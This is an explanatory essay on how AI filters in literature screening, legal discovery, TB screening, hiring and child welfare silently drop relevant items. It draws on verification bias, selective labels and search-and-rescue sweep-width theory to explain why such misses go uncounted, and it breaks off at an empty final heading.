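# Errors of omission when AI filters what people get to see

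## What an AI filter removes and why its mistakes stay hidden

An AI filter sorts a large collection of items and passes only some of them on to a person. Law firms use such filters on documents before a trial, health programs on chest X-rays, employers on job applications, and researchers on the thousands of papers that a literature search turns up. If the filter drops something the person needed, the person usually can't tell from the remaining items that anything is missing. These errors of omission are therefore much harder to notice and count than the useless items that a filter lets through.

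Systematic reviews are a good place to count an AI filter's mistakes. A systematic review gathers all the research on a question under rules fixed in advance, and normally two people judge every candidate paper independently. This is slow, so software firms now sell AI reviewers. In *Artificial Intelligence in Systematic Reviews*, Bishop, Sanderson and colleagues (2025) tested the AI reviewer in EasySLR, a web tool, on three reviews that people had already completed. One covered the economic burden of adult-onset Still's disease, a rare inflammatory illness. The other two covered how well treatments work for multiple sclerosis and for Still's disease. For the papers that had reached the full-text stage, the last round of screening, the team compared the AI's decisions with the final decisions of two independent human reviewers.

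The AI wrongly excluded 29 papers. Thirteen were from the economic review (45% of the AI's exclusions in that review), 14 from the review of Still's disease treatments (12%) and 2 from the multiple sclerosis review (1%). Bishop and colleagues then assessed how each missing paper would have affected its review. Seventeen of the 29 were primary publications, and 12 of those could have affected the results. These 12 covered a region or group of patients that no other included study covered, reported an outcome or time point missing elsewhere, or contradicted the other studies. The rest either belonged to studies already in the review or reported much the same findings.

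Nobody could have found these errors from the AI's output alone. The team could count 29 only because two people had already read every paper, the labor an AI reviewer is meant to save. Three reviews and one tool are limited evidence for a general error rate. The test also treats the human decisions as the truth, so if the people wrongly excluded a paper and the AI did too, the AI's exclusion counts as correct. The differences between reviews are harder to dismiss. In a companion abstract, *Give Us the Tools and We Will Finish the Job*, the same team reports that the AI found 79% of the eligible full texts in one of the treatment reviews and 93% in the other, but excluded 81% of the eligible texts in the economic review.

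### The basic measures

Suppose that a collection holds 100,000 items, of which 1,000 are relevant. A filter passes 10,000 items to human readers and drops 90,000.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on | 950 | 9,050 | 10,000 |
| Dropped | 50 | 89,950 | 90,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The 90,000 items the filter dropped are the *excluded pool*. Each of the 50 relevant items in it is a *false exclusion*, or miss. Five measures describe how well the filter performed.

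| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of all relevant items that the filter passed on | 950 of 1,000, or 95% |
| Miss rate | One minus recall | 50 of 1,000, or 5% |
| False omission rate | Share of the excluded pool that is in fact relevant | 50 of 90,000, or about 0.056% |
| Prevalence | Share of all items that are relevant | 1,000 of 100,000, or 1% |
| Review burden | Share of all items that people still have to look at | 10,000 of 100,000, or 10% |

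About one in ten of the items the filter passes on is relevant (950 of 10,000). A reader may find that tiresome, but it is still nearly ten times the proportion in the original collection. Lawyers call the false omission rate *elusion* and prevalence *richness*, and Relativity, which makes software for reviewing legal documents, reports both alongside recall.

The person in charge of this filter can fill in the top row of the table by reading the 10,000 items, but knows only the total for the middle row, 90,000. They can't work out from the top row how that total divides.

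### How a tiny error rate can hide poor recall

A false omission rate of 0.056% sounds superb. It means that 99.94% of the filter's exclusions were right. But the figure depends heavily on how rare relevant items were to begin with:

false omission rate = miss rate × prevalence ÷ share of items dropped

In the example, the false omission rate is 0.05 × 0.01 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.06%. A filter that dropped 90,000 items at random would have a rate of about 1%, because 1% of the collection is relevant. About 99% of its exclusions would be correct, even though it would lose about 90% of the relevant items.

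Suppose the excluded pool and its 50 misses stay the same, but the collection holds only 100 relevant items. Recall falls from 95% to 50%, while the false omission rate stays at 0.056%. With only 60 relevant items, recall would be 17% at the same false omission rate.

The law firm Sidley describes a discovery dispute in which one side sampled almost 2,400 documents from the pile it did not plan to hand over and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. At that rate, the full pile of about 660,000 documents would contain roughly 530 relevant ones. That could be a trivial loss or most of the evidence, depending on how many relevant documents the other side had already received, which the elusion rate doesn't measure. The special master, a court-appointed official who handles such disputes, warned that the rate might be "misleading". A later search found 28 relevant documents, none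 of which had been in the sample. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* describes a 2024 comparison of validation methods in which an elusion sample alone gave an estimated recall of 91%, while a fuller sampling design gave 55%.

Overall agreement between an AI and human reviewers is misleading for the same reason. Most abstracts in any literature search are irrelevant, so an AI can agree with the reviewers on most abstracts and still miss many of the eligible ones. At the title-and-abstract stage of the three systematic reviews, Bishop and colleagues found that the AI agreed with the human decisions 87% to 92% of the time. But it found only 59% to 80% of the eligible abstracts in the treatment reviews, and it excluded 81% of the eligible abstracts in the economic review. At the full-text stage of the multiple sclerosis review, only 1% of the AI's exclusions were wrong, but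 those two papers were at least 7% of the eligible ones.

### Why nobody notices a false exclusion

Readers notice only one of the two kinds of mistake. When one of the 9,050 irrelevant items reaches a reader, the reader opens it, sees that it is useless and puts it aside. This takes a little time, but it shows the reader the filter's mistake. If too many arrive, people complain and somebody adjusts the filter. Readers never see the 50 relevant items in the excluded pool, so those mistakes prompt no complaints or adjustments.

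A tuberculosis screening program shows how a filter's false alarms get corrected while its misses can stay hidden. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a mobile X-ray service in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila. Software scored each chest X-ray from 0 to 100 for signs of the disease. Anyone who scored above a cut-off, or who reported symptoms such as a long cough, gave a sputum sample for a laboratory test. The service screened 14,739 people in a year, referred about 4,000 of them because of their scores, and found 633 cases. The laboratory test corrected the error when a healthy person scored high, but a sick person with a low score and no symptoms went home untested.

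The team began with a cut-off of 25 and raised it twice. It moved to 28 after two weeks because there were more referrals than the laboratory could handle. Eight months later, the team looked at 473 samples from people who had scored between 28 and 31 and found that only 7 were positive. Raising the cut-off to 32 would have saved 402 tests and missed 7 of 340 cases, which the team judged acceptable. The choice was probably sensible, and it was made with more care than most. But the team could count the missed cases only because the program had been testing people in that band. Once the cut-off was 32, people with those scores and no symptoms stopped giving samples, so the program could no longer check how many cases it was missing among them.

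*The Unverified Negatives*, an essay by dgdalisay on this kind of screening, describes the result: "No incident is reported because no incident is recognized." The essay cites a study of Philippine screening in which 40,486 people had a low score and no symptoms and received no confirmatory test. Nobody knows how many of them were ill, and the number may be small. The essay's more worrying point is that the software could slowly get worse at reading the X-rays of a particular population. More sick people would then go home, and the program's data would show only that it was finding fewer cases, which could have many other explanations.

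Some misses are discovered. Staff in Tondo expected people whose disease progressed to come back later with symptoms, and one was glad that a radiologist could disagree with the software and refer a patient anyway. Neither safeguard is part of the filter, and a patient who comes back a year later looks like a new case unless someone checks the old score.

### Errors of omission and commission

Psychologists who study automation drew a related distinction long before current AI systems existed. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka defines an omission error as failing to notice a problem because an automated aid failed to detect it, and a commission error as following the aid's instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it. Outside aviation, *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, uses nearly identical definitions.

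Skitka had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft and respond to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding, but it did not announce six of the 100. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The students with the aid underestimated its reliability, guessing that it caught 81% of events when it caught 94%, so blind trust does not explain the difference. They still did better overall than the students without it, because they did better on the events it announced.

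Software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions has a similar effect. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the system gave no alert than when they had no system. Omission errors outnumbered commission errors in that experiment, but clearly so in only one of three conditions. In Skitka's experiment, commission errors were more common (3.92 out of six chances), so these results don't show that people are generally more prone to omission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds evidence of over-reliance in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, which varies in strength with the task, interface and accountability.

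If anything, these experiments understate how often people would miss what an AI filter leaves out. Skitka's students always had accurate gauges in front of them and could have caught every event the automation failed to report by looking at them. People who rely on a filter often have no such independent source to check. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) predicts that when an AI leaves out a finding, a clinician will not recover it independently. This prediction is inferred from the older research and concerns a clinician who can still look at the scan. If the filter withholds the scan itself, even a perfectly alert clinician cannot recover the finding.

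### Four ways of removing an option

How much a person can still recover depends on how the system removes things. The bluntest way is outright rejection by the software itself, which is one of the allegations in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over age discrimination in hiring software. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) let the claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over whom the company's AI "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" without recommending them. Four plaintiffs say they received automated rejections for jobs whose requirements they met. Workday denies that it screens anyone out, and the court has not ruled on whether the software discriminates. A rejected item is recoverable only if the system keeps it. Workday hosts the applicants' data and told the court that it can look up an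 applicant's skills-match score if the employer consents. A record therefore survives, though the job may well have closed by the time anyone checks it.

Omissions are easier to reverse when the filter ranks items and applies a cut-off, as in Tondo. Items below the cut-off keep their scores, so lowering it is enough to recover them, as long as they are still within reach. X-rays can be stored, but the people in them may have moved away. Staff in Tondo worried about this because many residents come to work at the port and then leave.

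A shortlist fixes the number of places instead of the score, so a good item can be left out just because the competition was strong that day. In practice, shortlists and cut-offs can overlap. The Tondo laboratory could handle 30 referrals a day from up to 87 people screened, so the team set its cut-off to keep referrals under 35%. Items left off a shortlist can be recovered if the software keeps the full ranking, but not if it outputs ten names and discards the rest. Even a full ranking does not include options the software never generated.

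The mildest way to filter an item is to give it less human attention. Workday's skills-matching tool grades applicants from "strong" to "low", and employers can still open applications marked "low", though they may not. Oikonomidi, Pavithran and colleagues, in *Performance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) as a Second Reviewer in Title/Abstract Screening*, describe a more deliberate version in 18 systematic reviews of cancer research. Two people screened abstracts until they had found at least 90% of the relevant ones that the software predicted. An AI then replaced one of them for the remaining 28,676 abstracts, while the other person kept reading. In 16 of the 18 reviews, the AI and the person agreed at least 99% of the time. But so few relevant abstracts were left that an AI that excluded everything might have scored about as well, so the agreement rate is weak evidence about recall.

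This arrangement still has an advantage, because a person reads every abstract. When the AI excludes an abstract that the person would include, the disagreement goes to a third reviewer, who can catch the mistake. But if the AI and the person both wrongly exclude an abstract, there is no disagreement to review and the mistake goes unnoticed.

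## Why the cases people reviewed cannot show what was missed

In the example of 100,000 items, reviewers read the 10,000 that the filter passed on and find 950 relevant ones. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that no statistical method can use these results to give a useful guarantee about how many relevant items the filter dropped. This holds even if the vendor provides the filter's score for every item and the full text of the 90,000 dropped items, as long as nobody judges whether any of the dropped items are relevant.

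### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose someone claims to have a method that calculates a maximum for the number of misses from the filter's decisions, the reviewers' judgments on the passed items and any amount of unlabelled data (items nobody has judged). For this to be a 95% guarantee, the maximum must be at least as large as the true number of misses 95% of the time, whichever items are relevant.

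Suppose 50 of the 90,000 dropped items are relevant in one world, and all 90,000 are relevant in another. The passed items, the reviewers' judgments, the scores and the texts are the same in both, so the method has the same input and gives the same answer. In the second world, any maximum below 90,000 is wrong, so the method must return at least 90,000 at least 95% of the time. It must therefore do the same in the first world. That maximum adds no information, because the reviewers already knew that the filter couldn't have missed more items than it dropped. The guaranteed recall would be 950 of 90,950, or about 1%.

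The second world is implausible, but a more plausible one causes the same problem. If 950 of the dropped items were relevant instead of 50, recall would be 50% instead of 95%, and the reviewers would have read exactly the same 10,000 items. To rule this out, they need a reason to think relevant items are rare in the excluded pool. They might assume, for example, that relevant items become steadily rarer as the filter's scores fall. That may well be true, and assuming it is compatible with the theorem, but the reviewers can't confirm it from the passed items, and their estimate is only as good as the assumption. The alternative is to have someone judge a sample of the excluded pool.

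The result also applies to AI systems that search a library for passages and then write an answer from them. Someone who compares the answer with the retrieved passages can tell whether the AI used them faithfully, but not whether the search missed a better passage.

### Verification bias in medical tests

Medical researchers met this problem decades ago. People with an abnormal screening result usually go on to a definitive test such as a biopsy, while most people with a normal result go home. Judging the screening test only on people who had the definitive one leads to *verification bias*. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found this bias in 54% of 112 diagnostic studies. It is sometimes unavoidable. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, give the example of scans for cancer that has spread. A surgeon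 can take tissue from a bright spot on the scan, but if the scan is clear, the surgeon doesn't know where to put the needle.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, use a hypothetical program that screens 500 people for cancer.

| Imaging result | People screened | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found disease |
|---|---|---|---|
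| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, imaging detected 50 of 55 cases, a sensitivity (the medical word for recall) of 91%. But three-quarters of the people with abnormal images had a biopsy and only a tenth of those with normal images did, so most of the missed cases were never found.

The standard correction, which Begg and Greenes published in 1983, assumes that among people with the same imaging result, those who had no biopsy have the disease as often as those who did. Of the 100 people with abnormal images, 75 had biopsies and 50 of those had the disease, which implies about 67 cases among all 100. Of the 400 people with normal images, 40 had biopsies and 5 of those had the disease, which implies 50 cases among all 400. Imaging therefore caught about 67 of an estimated 117 cases, so its sensitivity falls from 91% to 57%.

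The correction works only if nothing except the imaging result influences who has a biopsy. In practice, a doctor might order one despite a normal image because the patient has symptoms or a family history. The 40 people biopsied after a normal image would then be more likely to have the disease than the other 360 with normal images. If only 2% of those 360 had the disease, the true sensitivity would be about 85%. Without any assumption about them, it could be between 15% and 93%. Newer methods estimate each missing result from patients with similar records, which helps when the records contain the doctor's reasons. But de Groot and colleagues point out that researchers can't use the data they have to test whether unrecorded reasons also mattered.

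Even when the assumption holds, the corrected sensitivity can depend on a handful of people. If the 40 biopsies had found two cases instead of five, it would be 77%. With one case it would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers found a real study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it had found no misses. A single miss would have lowered that to 70%.

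A simpler check on people with negative results may not solve the problem either. In one study of an elbow test, patients with a positive result had an X-ray, while the others were supposed to get a phone call 7 to 10 days later. However, 181 patients with negative results had an X-ray anyway. When de Groot and colleagues used these X-rays to correct the figures, the share of negative results that were right fell below the 97% the test needed to rule out fractures.

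All these corrections need at least a few definitive results from people who tested negative. If nobody ever examines what an AI filter drops, there is no equivalent of the 40 biopsies, and the corrections can't be made.

### Selective labels in bail and lending

A tumor is there whether or not anyone takes a biopsy, but in bail and lending, the decision can prevent the outcome from happening. A detained defendant has almost no chance to skip court, and an applicant who never gets a loan can't default on it. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named the problem that arises when people's past decisions determine which outcomes, or labels, appear in the data.

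D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, ran into this problem while advising a company that made very small loans. When the AI would have refused someone whom a loan officer had approved, the repayment record showed who was right. When the AI would have approved someone whom the officer had refused, there was no repayment record. Those applicants might all have repaid or all have defaulted, so the data could only put limits on how well the AI would have done.

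Lakkaraju and colleagues' solution, which they call *contraction*, relies on differences between judges. Suppose a court assigns defendants to judges at random, and the most lenient judge releases 90% of them while a stricter judge releases 80%. Researchers start with the people the lenient judge released, since they know what those people did. They then let the algorithm detain the riskiest of them until only 80% of that judge's original caseload remains free, so that they can fairly compare the algorithm's failures with the stricter judge's.

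If the court instead sends the lenient judge easier cases, the algorithm will look better than it is. Contraction also provides no information about the 10% of defendants whom even the lenient judge detains.

Random assignment alone usually can't show exactly how all the defendants would have behaved if released. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, show that an exact answer requires a further assumption about the unrecorded factors behind decisions and outcomes, which they consider often implausible. Without that assumption, the data give a range. Suppose the stricter judge releases 80% of defendants, and 8% of the whole caseload is released and then skips court. If everyone were released, between 8% and 28% would skip court, depending on how the 20% in jail would have behaved. Suppose the more lenient judge releases 90%, and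 12% of the caseload is released and then skips court, which gives a range of 12% to 22%. Because both judges see the same mix of people, the true share must fall within both ranges, so it lies between 12% and 22%.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose using agreement among experts to fill some of the gaps. If experts consistently reject a certain kind of case, the method assumes they are right and records the outcome as negative. This provides data on the people contraction can't cover, but if the experts all make the same mistake, the recorded outcomes will be wrong too.

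In *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, Steging and Zbiegień (2026) trained models on 90,732 Pennsylvania court cases to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court. They tried five ways of handling defendants whose detention hid the answer: assuming all of them would have appeared, assuming none would have, leaving them out, leaving them out but giving more weight to similar people who went free, and copying the outcomes of similar people who went free. The choice among these methods changed the predictions more than the choice of model did, and no data could show which method was right.

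Reweighting is a popular remedy, but it made almost no difference to the Pennsylvania predictions and helped little in Chen and colleagues' experiments, which hid some of the known outcomes of 10,459 home loans. Reweighting can make the observed cases resemble the full population only on characteristics recorded in the data.

An AI filter can make omissions harder to detect than they were when people decided. When 20 recruiters read applications, a candidate whom one would reject might reach another who says yes, and researchers can learn from the difference. A single filter that replaces all 20 rejects the same kind of candidate every time, so researchers lose that comparison.

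### Filters that learn from their own choices

Developers often retrain a filter on the judgments people make while using it. According to a presentation by IBM Research (2021), the most common approach to decisions of this kind is to update the model only on accepted individuals. Retraining this way makes the filter better at sorting the kinds of items it already passes but teaches it nothing about the kinds it rejects.

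Suppose 40 of the 50 missed items in the example discuss the subject in an older vocabulary. No reviewer sees them, so they never enter the training data as relevant examples. The reviewers mark 9,050 passed items as irrelevant, and the filter learns to drop more items like those. If the next collection also holds 1,000 relevant items, the filter might pass only 6,000 items, 900 of them relevant. The share of relevant items among those passed would rise from 9.5% to 15%. Reviewers would probably be pleased, although misses would have doubled to 100.

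The loop gets worse if developers treat each rejection as evidence that it was right. Steging and Zbiegień warn of this in the case of a bail model that counts every detained defendant as someone who would have skipped court. The model then gives similar defendants a high risk score, judges detain them, and their detention becomes further evidence for the next version.

A child-welfare system in Latin America shows how past decisions can shape what a model detects. The auditing organization Eticas examined the system in 2019 and 2020, but the bodies that commissioned the audit never released the report. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) presents the findings without naming the country. The model scored 3.9 million children using 280 variables, such as education and criminal records, and suggested alerts for the 5% with the highest scores.

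The system was meant to find children whose rights were at risk, but its model predicts entry into a protection program that separates a child from the family. The auditors tested five possible substitutes for the risk and found that the developers had chosen this one because the model could predict it best. But many children suffer severe harm without entering such a program, because there are no places, a judge decides against it, or the agency never hears of the case. The model therefore points caseworkers to children who resemble the agency's past caseload. A child with a relative who had passed through the agency was almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction. Migrant children were probably underrepresented in the data because many have no national identification number.

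The developers reported an AUC of 0.94, which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen child who entered the program higher than a randomly chosen child who didn't. At the threshold for alerts, the model caught only 73% of the children who entered the program. That figure measures recall against the agency's past decisions, so nobody can calculate the model's recall for children the agency never reached.

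Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't report that anyone retrained the model, so this case shows only the conditions for a feedback loop. But if alerts send caseworkers mainly to familiar kinds of families, new cases will also come mainly from those kinds of families. A model trained on those cases would be even less likely to find other families.

### Why a validated filter still needs checking

A vendor can measure a filter's misses before selling it by testing it on a collection in which people have judged every item. The impossibility result does not apply to such a test, because people also judged the items the filter dropped. But the figure holds for later collections only if they are similar to the one tested.

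A change in prevalence can change some of the figures even when the software stays the same. Suppose the filter in the example still catches 95% of relevant items and passes about 9% of irrelevant ones, but relevant items now make up 5% of the collection instead of 1%. The filter drops 250 of the 5,000 relevant items, and the false omission rate rises from 0.056% to about 0.29%. Anyone who relied on the old rate would underestimate the misses by a factor of about five.

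A filter's recall can change when the mix of cases changes. For example, if a filter finds 99% of familiar relevant items but only 59% of unfamiliar ones, its recall falls as the unfamiliar ones make up a larger share of the relevant items.

| | Relevant items at validation | Found | Relevant items a year later | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kind | 900 | 891 | 364 | 360 |
| Unfamiliar kind | 100 | 59 | 1,000 | 590 |
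| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 1,364 | 950 |

Reviewers find 950 relevant items both times, but recall has fallen from 95% to 70%. A reviewer who can tell the two kinds apart might notice that the unfamiliar kind has become far more common, which would be a useful warning. But the reviewer could calculate the number of misses only by assuming that the filter still finds 59% of the unfamiliar kind, and can't check that assumption using the passed items.

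Real tests perform differently on different groups. *The effect of validation group bias on screening tests* (1985) shows that the bias in measured accuracy for a heart disease test depends on how many people have symptoms and on how well the test works for those with and without symptoms. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe an audit of Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. In data from one hospital, the system missed 5% to 6% of cases overall, but it missed disproportionately many among women aged 18 to 59. A hospital that treats more of these women could therefore expect a higher miss rate. The AI reviewer that Bishop and colleagues tested did far better on the treatment reviews than on the economic one.

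Validation collections can also be too easy. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* explains that researchers who recruit sick and healthy people separately often end up with clearer cases than doctors see in practice. Other collections leave out whole groups. The child-welfare model's developers excluded children aged 16 and 17, and children with no information about their parents, from both training and testing. The model still scored these children every month, so when it launched, nobody had measured how many of them it missed.

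Changing the filter can also make an earlier figure out of date. If developers use the misses an audit found to repair the filter, the new version will probably do well on those items even if it does poorly on others. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore require fresh judgments to certify the repaired filter, unless the original audit plan allowed for several rounds.

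## How search theory measures what a sensor misses

A rescue team that searches a wood for a missing hiker and finds nobody has much the same problem as a person reading a filter's output. The hiker may be somewhere else, or may be behind a log the team walked past. The team can use search theory to calculate how likely it was to find the hiker if the hiker was there, though not to determine which of these happened.

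Search theory began with the hunt for German submarines in the Second World War. B. O. Koopman, of the US Navy's Operations Evaluation Group, cited no earlier scientific work on search in his 1946 report because none existed. He asked how likely a given sensor is to detect a given object, and how a navy should divide limited search effort between places. The US Coast Guard adapted his answers in the 1950s for finding people lost at sea. Land rescue teams were much slower to adopt the theory. Cooper, Frost and Robe (2003), in *Compatibility of Land SAR Procedures with Search Theory*, found no sign that anyone had ever tried to apply it to land searches as a whole.

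### Sweep width

A searcher is more likely to notice an object close to their path than one far to the side. Koopman described this with a *lateral range curve*. An object's lateral range is its distance from the searcher's path at the closest point. The curve shows the chance of detecting the object in one pass at each distance. That chance includes the effects of everything that can happen during the pass, such as a gap in the trees or a moment when the searcher looks away.

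*Sweep width*, or W, is the total area under this curve, expressed as a single length. If a searcher finds everything within 10 m on either side of the track and nothing beyond, the sweep width is 20 m. A second searcher who finds half the objects within 20 m on either side and none beyond also has a sweep width of 20 m, because both find the same number of evenly scattered objects per kilometer walked. For any searcher, the number of objects missed inside the sweep width equals the number detected outside it.

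Sweep width therefore differs from how far someone can see. A small, bright object may be visible from far away in the right conditions and still be harder to find, on average, than a larger, duller one.

### Search coverage and the random search formula

Multiplying the sweep width by the length of the track gives the area that the searcher has effectively swept. *Search coverage*, or C, compares this with the size of the area:

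search coverage = sweep width × track length ÷ area

Suppose a team has a sweep width of 40 m and walks 25 km of track inside one square kilometer. Its search coverage is 0.04 × 25 ÷ 1, which equals 1. Even at this coverage, real teams miss some ground because they wander and cross other ground twice. A team would search the whole square if it saw everything within 20 m, saw nothing beyond that, and walked perfectly straight lines 40 m apart.

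Koopman worked out the chance of detection for a path that wanders at random, and the U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) sets out the derivation. Assume that the target stays still and is equally likely to be anywhere in the area. Cut the track into *n* short pieces, scattered independently of each other. Each piece sweeps an area of WL/n, where L is the length of the whole track, so its chance of finding the target is C/n and its chance of missing is 1 − C/n. The search fails only if every piece misses, which has a probability of (1 − C/n)ⁿ. As the pieces become shorter and more numerous, this approaches e^(−C). The result is the *random search formula*:

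probability of detection = 1 − e^(−C)

With a search coverage of 1, the team has a 63% chance of finding a hiker who is in the square. If it doubles its effort to 50 km of track, the chance rises to 86%, and at 75 km it is 95%. Each extra 25 km removes 63% of the remaining chance of a miss, so the gains shrink and the chance of finding the hiker never reaches 100%.

More orderly searches do better. The table compares three cases for the same square kilometer and the same sweep width.

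| Type of search | Probability of detection after 25 km | Track needed for 79% |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect sensor, exact parallel lines | 100% | 20 km |
| Koopman's model of human sight, exact parallel lines | 79% | 25 km |
| Random path | 63% | 39 km |

Koopman built the middle case around an aircraft crew looking for the wakes of warships. Rescue services used it as their standard for about 50 years, mostly to look for much smaller things. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, it often predicts detection surprisingly well for moderate to large objects in ideal conditions, but generally overestimates it for small objects or in poor conditions. Planners who relied on it in bad weather would have overestimated how well they had searched an area. Exact parallel lines are also hard to achieve when the target is drifting or the navigator is unsure of the position. Once the typical position error is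 as large as the sweep width, careful lines are little better than a random path, and the random search formula is the safer choice.

### Looking in the right place

The probability of detection assumes that the target is in the area. To find the probability that the search succeeds, the planner must multiply it by the chance that the target is there at all:

probability of success = chance the target is in the area × probability of detection

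If there is a 60% chance that the hiker is in the square, the first 25 km of track give a 38% chance of success. The next 25 km raise it to 52%, but no amount of walking in that square can raise it above 60%. A team can truthfully report a high probability of detection even when the search was almost certain to fail because the hiker was in the next valley. For many years, search manuals gave planners a way to estimate the probability of detection but left out the other two quantities.

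"Searched" is therefore a matter of degree. Two squares may both have a tick on the planner's map even though the team in the first had a 30% chance of finding the hiker if he was there, and the team in the second had a 95% chance. Finding nobody in a square makes it less likely that the hiker is there, but the drop is much smaller for the first square than for the second.

### Measuring sweep width with hidden dummies

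Researchers have to measure sweep width in the field, using objects whose positions they know. Koester, Cooper and colleagues ran five such trials in different parts of the United States for *Sweep Width Estimation for Ground Search and Rescue* (2004). The largest took place in woods at Lansdowne, Virginia, during a conference of rescue workers. The team stuffed painters' coveralls with cardboard to make adult-sized dummies, some white with an orange vest, some blue and some green. They used random numbers to choose how far along the course each dummy lay, on which side and how far from the track.

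Thirty-one searchers then walked the 2.8 km course separately, each with a recorder who noted every sighting. Each searcher had 41 chances to spot a dummy, for a total of 1,271. Because the team knew where the dummies were, it could also count the misses. It found the distance at which the number of misses closer to the track equaled the number of detections farther away, and doubled it to get the sweep width. The sweep width was 73 m for the orange and white dummies, 54 m for the blue ones and 31 m for the green ones. The estimates after only seven searchers were 73, 56 and 31 m.

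The random search formula was less precise. Using these sweep widths, it predicted that searchers would detect 50% of the orange and white dummies, 40% of the blue and 38% of the green. They actually detected 62%, 54% and 29%, so the formula underestimated detection of the easier dummies and overestimated detection of the hardest. The test was lenient because the sweep widths came from the same walks. But one walk along a marked course is quite unlike the scattered path that the formula assumes, so the errors provide little evidence of how well it would work in a real search.

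One of the random positions at Lansdowne fell in a ditch six feet deep, where no searcher could have seen a dummy. The team moved the dummy but kept the original position in the data as a miss for everyone, because real search areas have ditches too. Cooper and colleagues report that in an earlier trial of searches from the air, seven volunteers played unconscious people under cover, and the aircrews found none of them. Unlike the Lansdowne team, that trial left all seven misses out of its combined detection rates.

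### How much sweep width varies

Sweep width depends heavily on the object being sought. The table shows the sweep widths that Koester and colleagues measured in a dense, wet forest in Washington State. The last column applies the random search formula to a team that walks 25 km in one square kilometer of that forest.

| Object | Sweep width | Probability of detection |
|---|---|---|
| White dummy with orange vest | 36 m | 59% |
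| Blue dummy | 32 m | 55% |
| Green dummy | 17 m | 35% |
| Orange glove | 8 m | 18% |

The same walk through the same forest therefore has four different probabilities of detection, but land-search manuals have tended to use just one. Cooper and colleagues quote a typical question for a returning team about how many of ten clues of varying size it would have found. They object that the answer ignores how much easier some clues are to detect than others.

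Terrain matters about as much. The sweep width for the orange and white dummies was 36 m in Washington, 82 m among Californian oaks and 142 m in a leafless Virginia wood in March, although Koester and colleagues warn against using the Virginia figure because it rests on only four dummies. The order of the colours reversed in New Mexico, where the blue dummies were slightly easier to find than the orange and white ones (67 m against 62 m), possibly because the ground was rust-brown and dotted with white patches of sunlight.

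Differences between searchers also depended on the object. In California, people on foot had larger sweep widths than riders for the orange and white dummies (82 m against 57 m) and the blue ones (61 m against 33 m). Riders did better with the green dummies (22 m against 16 m), and the two groups tied on white hats. The six color-blind searchers found slightly fewer orange and white dummies than other searchers but more green ones. Three searchers who felt drowsy detected 8% fewer orange and white dummies than alert searchers, but 51% fewer green ones. Three people are far too few to establish a rule, but if the pattern is real, a test with only bright dummies would barely show the effect of drowsiness.

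More experienced searchers did not detect more dummies or judge their own performance more accurately. Searchers' estimates of the share of dummies they had found were off by about 24 percentage points on average. Nearly half guessed too high and 30% guessed too low, so halving the estimates, as some planners did for inexperienced teams, would not correct them. Searchers who gave higher estimates tended to have found slightly less.

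### From sensors to AI filters

Recall is the closest equivalent, for an AI filter, of the probability of detection. Both measure how often a search finds a target that is there. Suppose a literature database holds 80% of the relevant papers on a subject, and a filter passes on 95% of those. The reader gets 76% of the relevant papers. Improving the filter can add at most four percentage points, because the other 20% of relevant papers are not in the database.

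A filter's miss rate depends on the filter, the kind of item and the collection, just as sweep width depends on the searcher, the object and the terrain. The earlier filter had 95% recall overall, but it found 99% of familiar items and only 59% of unfamiliar ones. Quoting only the overall figure is like quoting one probability of detection for both an orange vest and a glove. It also makes comparisons between filters unreliable, because the filter with the better overall recall may be worse at finding the items that matter most. In California, people on foot similarly had the advantage until they were looking for green dummies.

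The miss rate also depends on the cut-off. Forrest (1975) explains in *Some Notes on Search, Detection and Localization Modeling* that the rule for deciding when a signal counts as a target determines both the chance of detection and the chance of a false alarm. When the tuberculosis program in Tondo raised its cut-off, its software missed more cases, although it read the X-rays the same way as before. A published miss rate is therefore of little use to someone who runs the same filter with a different cut-off.

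The method of the field trials also works well for testing AI filters. A tester needs items whose relevance was established independently of the filter, either by having people judge a whole collection or by planting relevant items in the filter's input. The test needs enough items of each important kind to calculate separate miss rates. The tester should choose them by a fixed rule, since picking memorable examples would probably favor the easy ones. Items that no filter could recognize should stay in the count. If a relevant contract is an illegible scan, the lawyer still doesn't receive it, and leaving it out of the test would repeat the mistake of the air-search trial.

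A filter's own confidence should not replace such a test either. Its confidence may be more accurate than the searchers' was, but the only way to find out is to compare it with the filter's results on known items.

### Where the comparison breaks down

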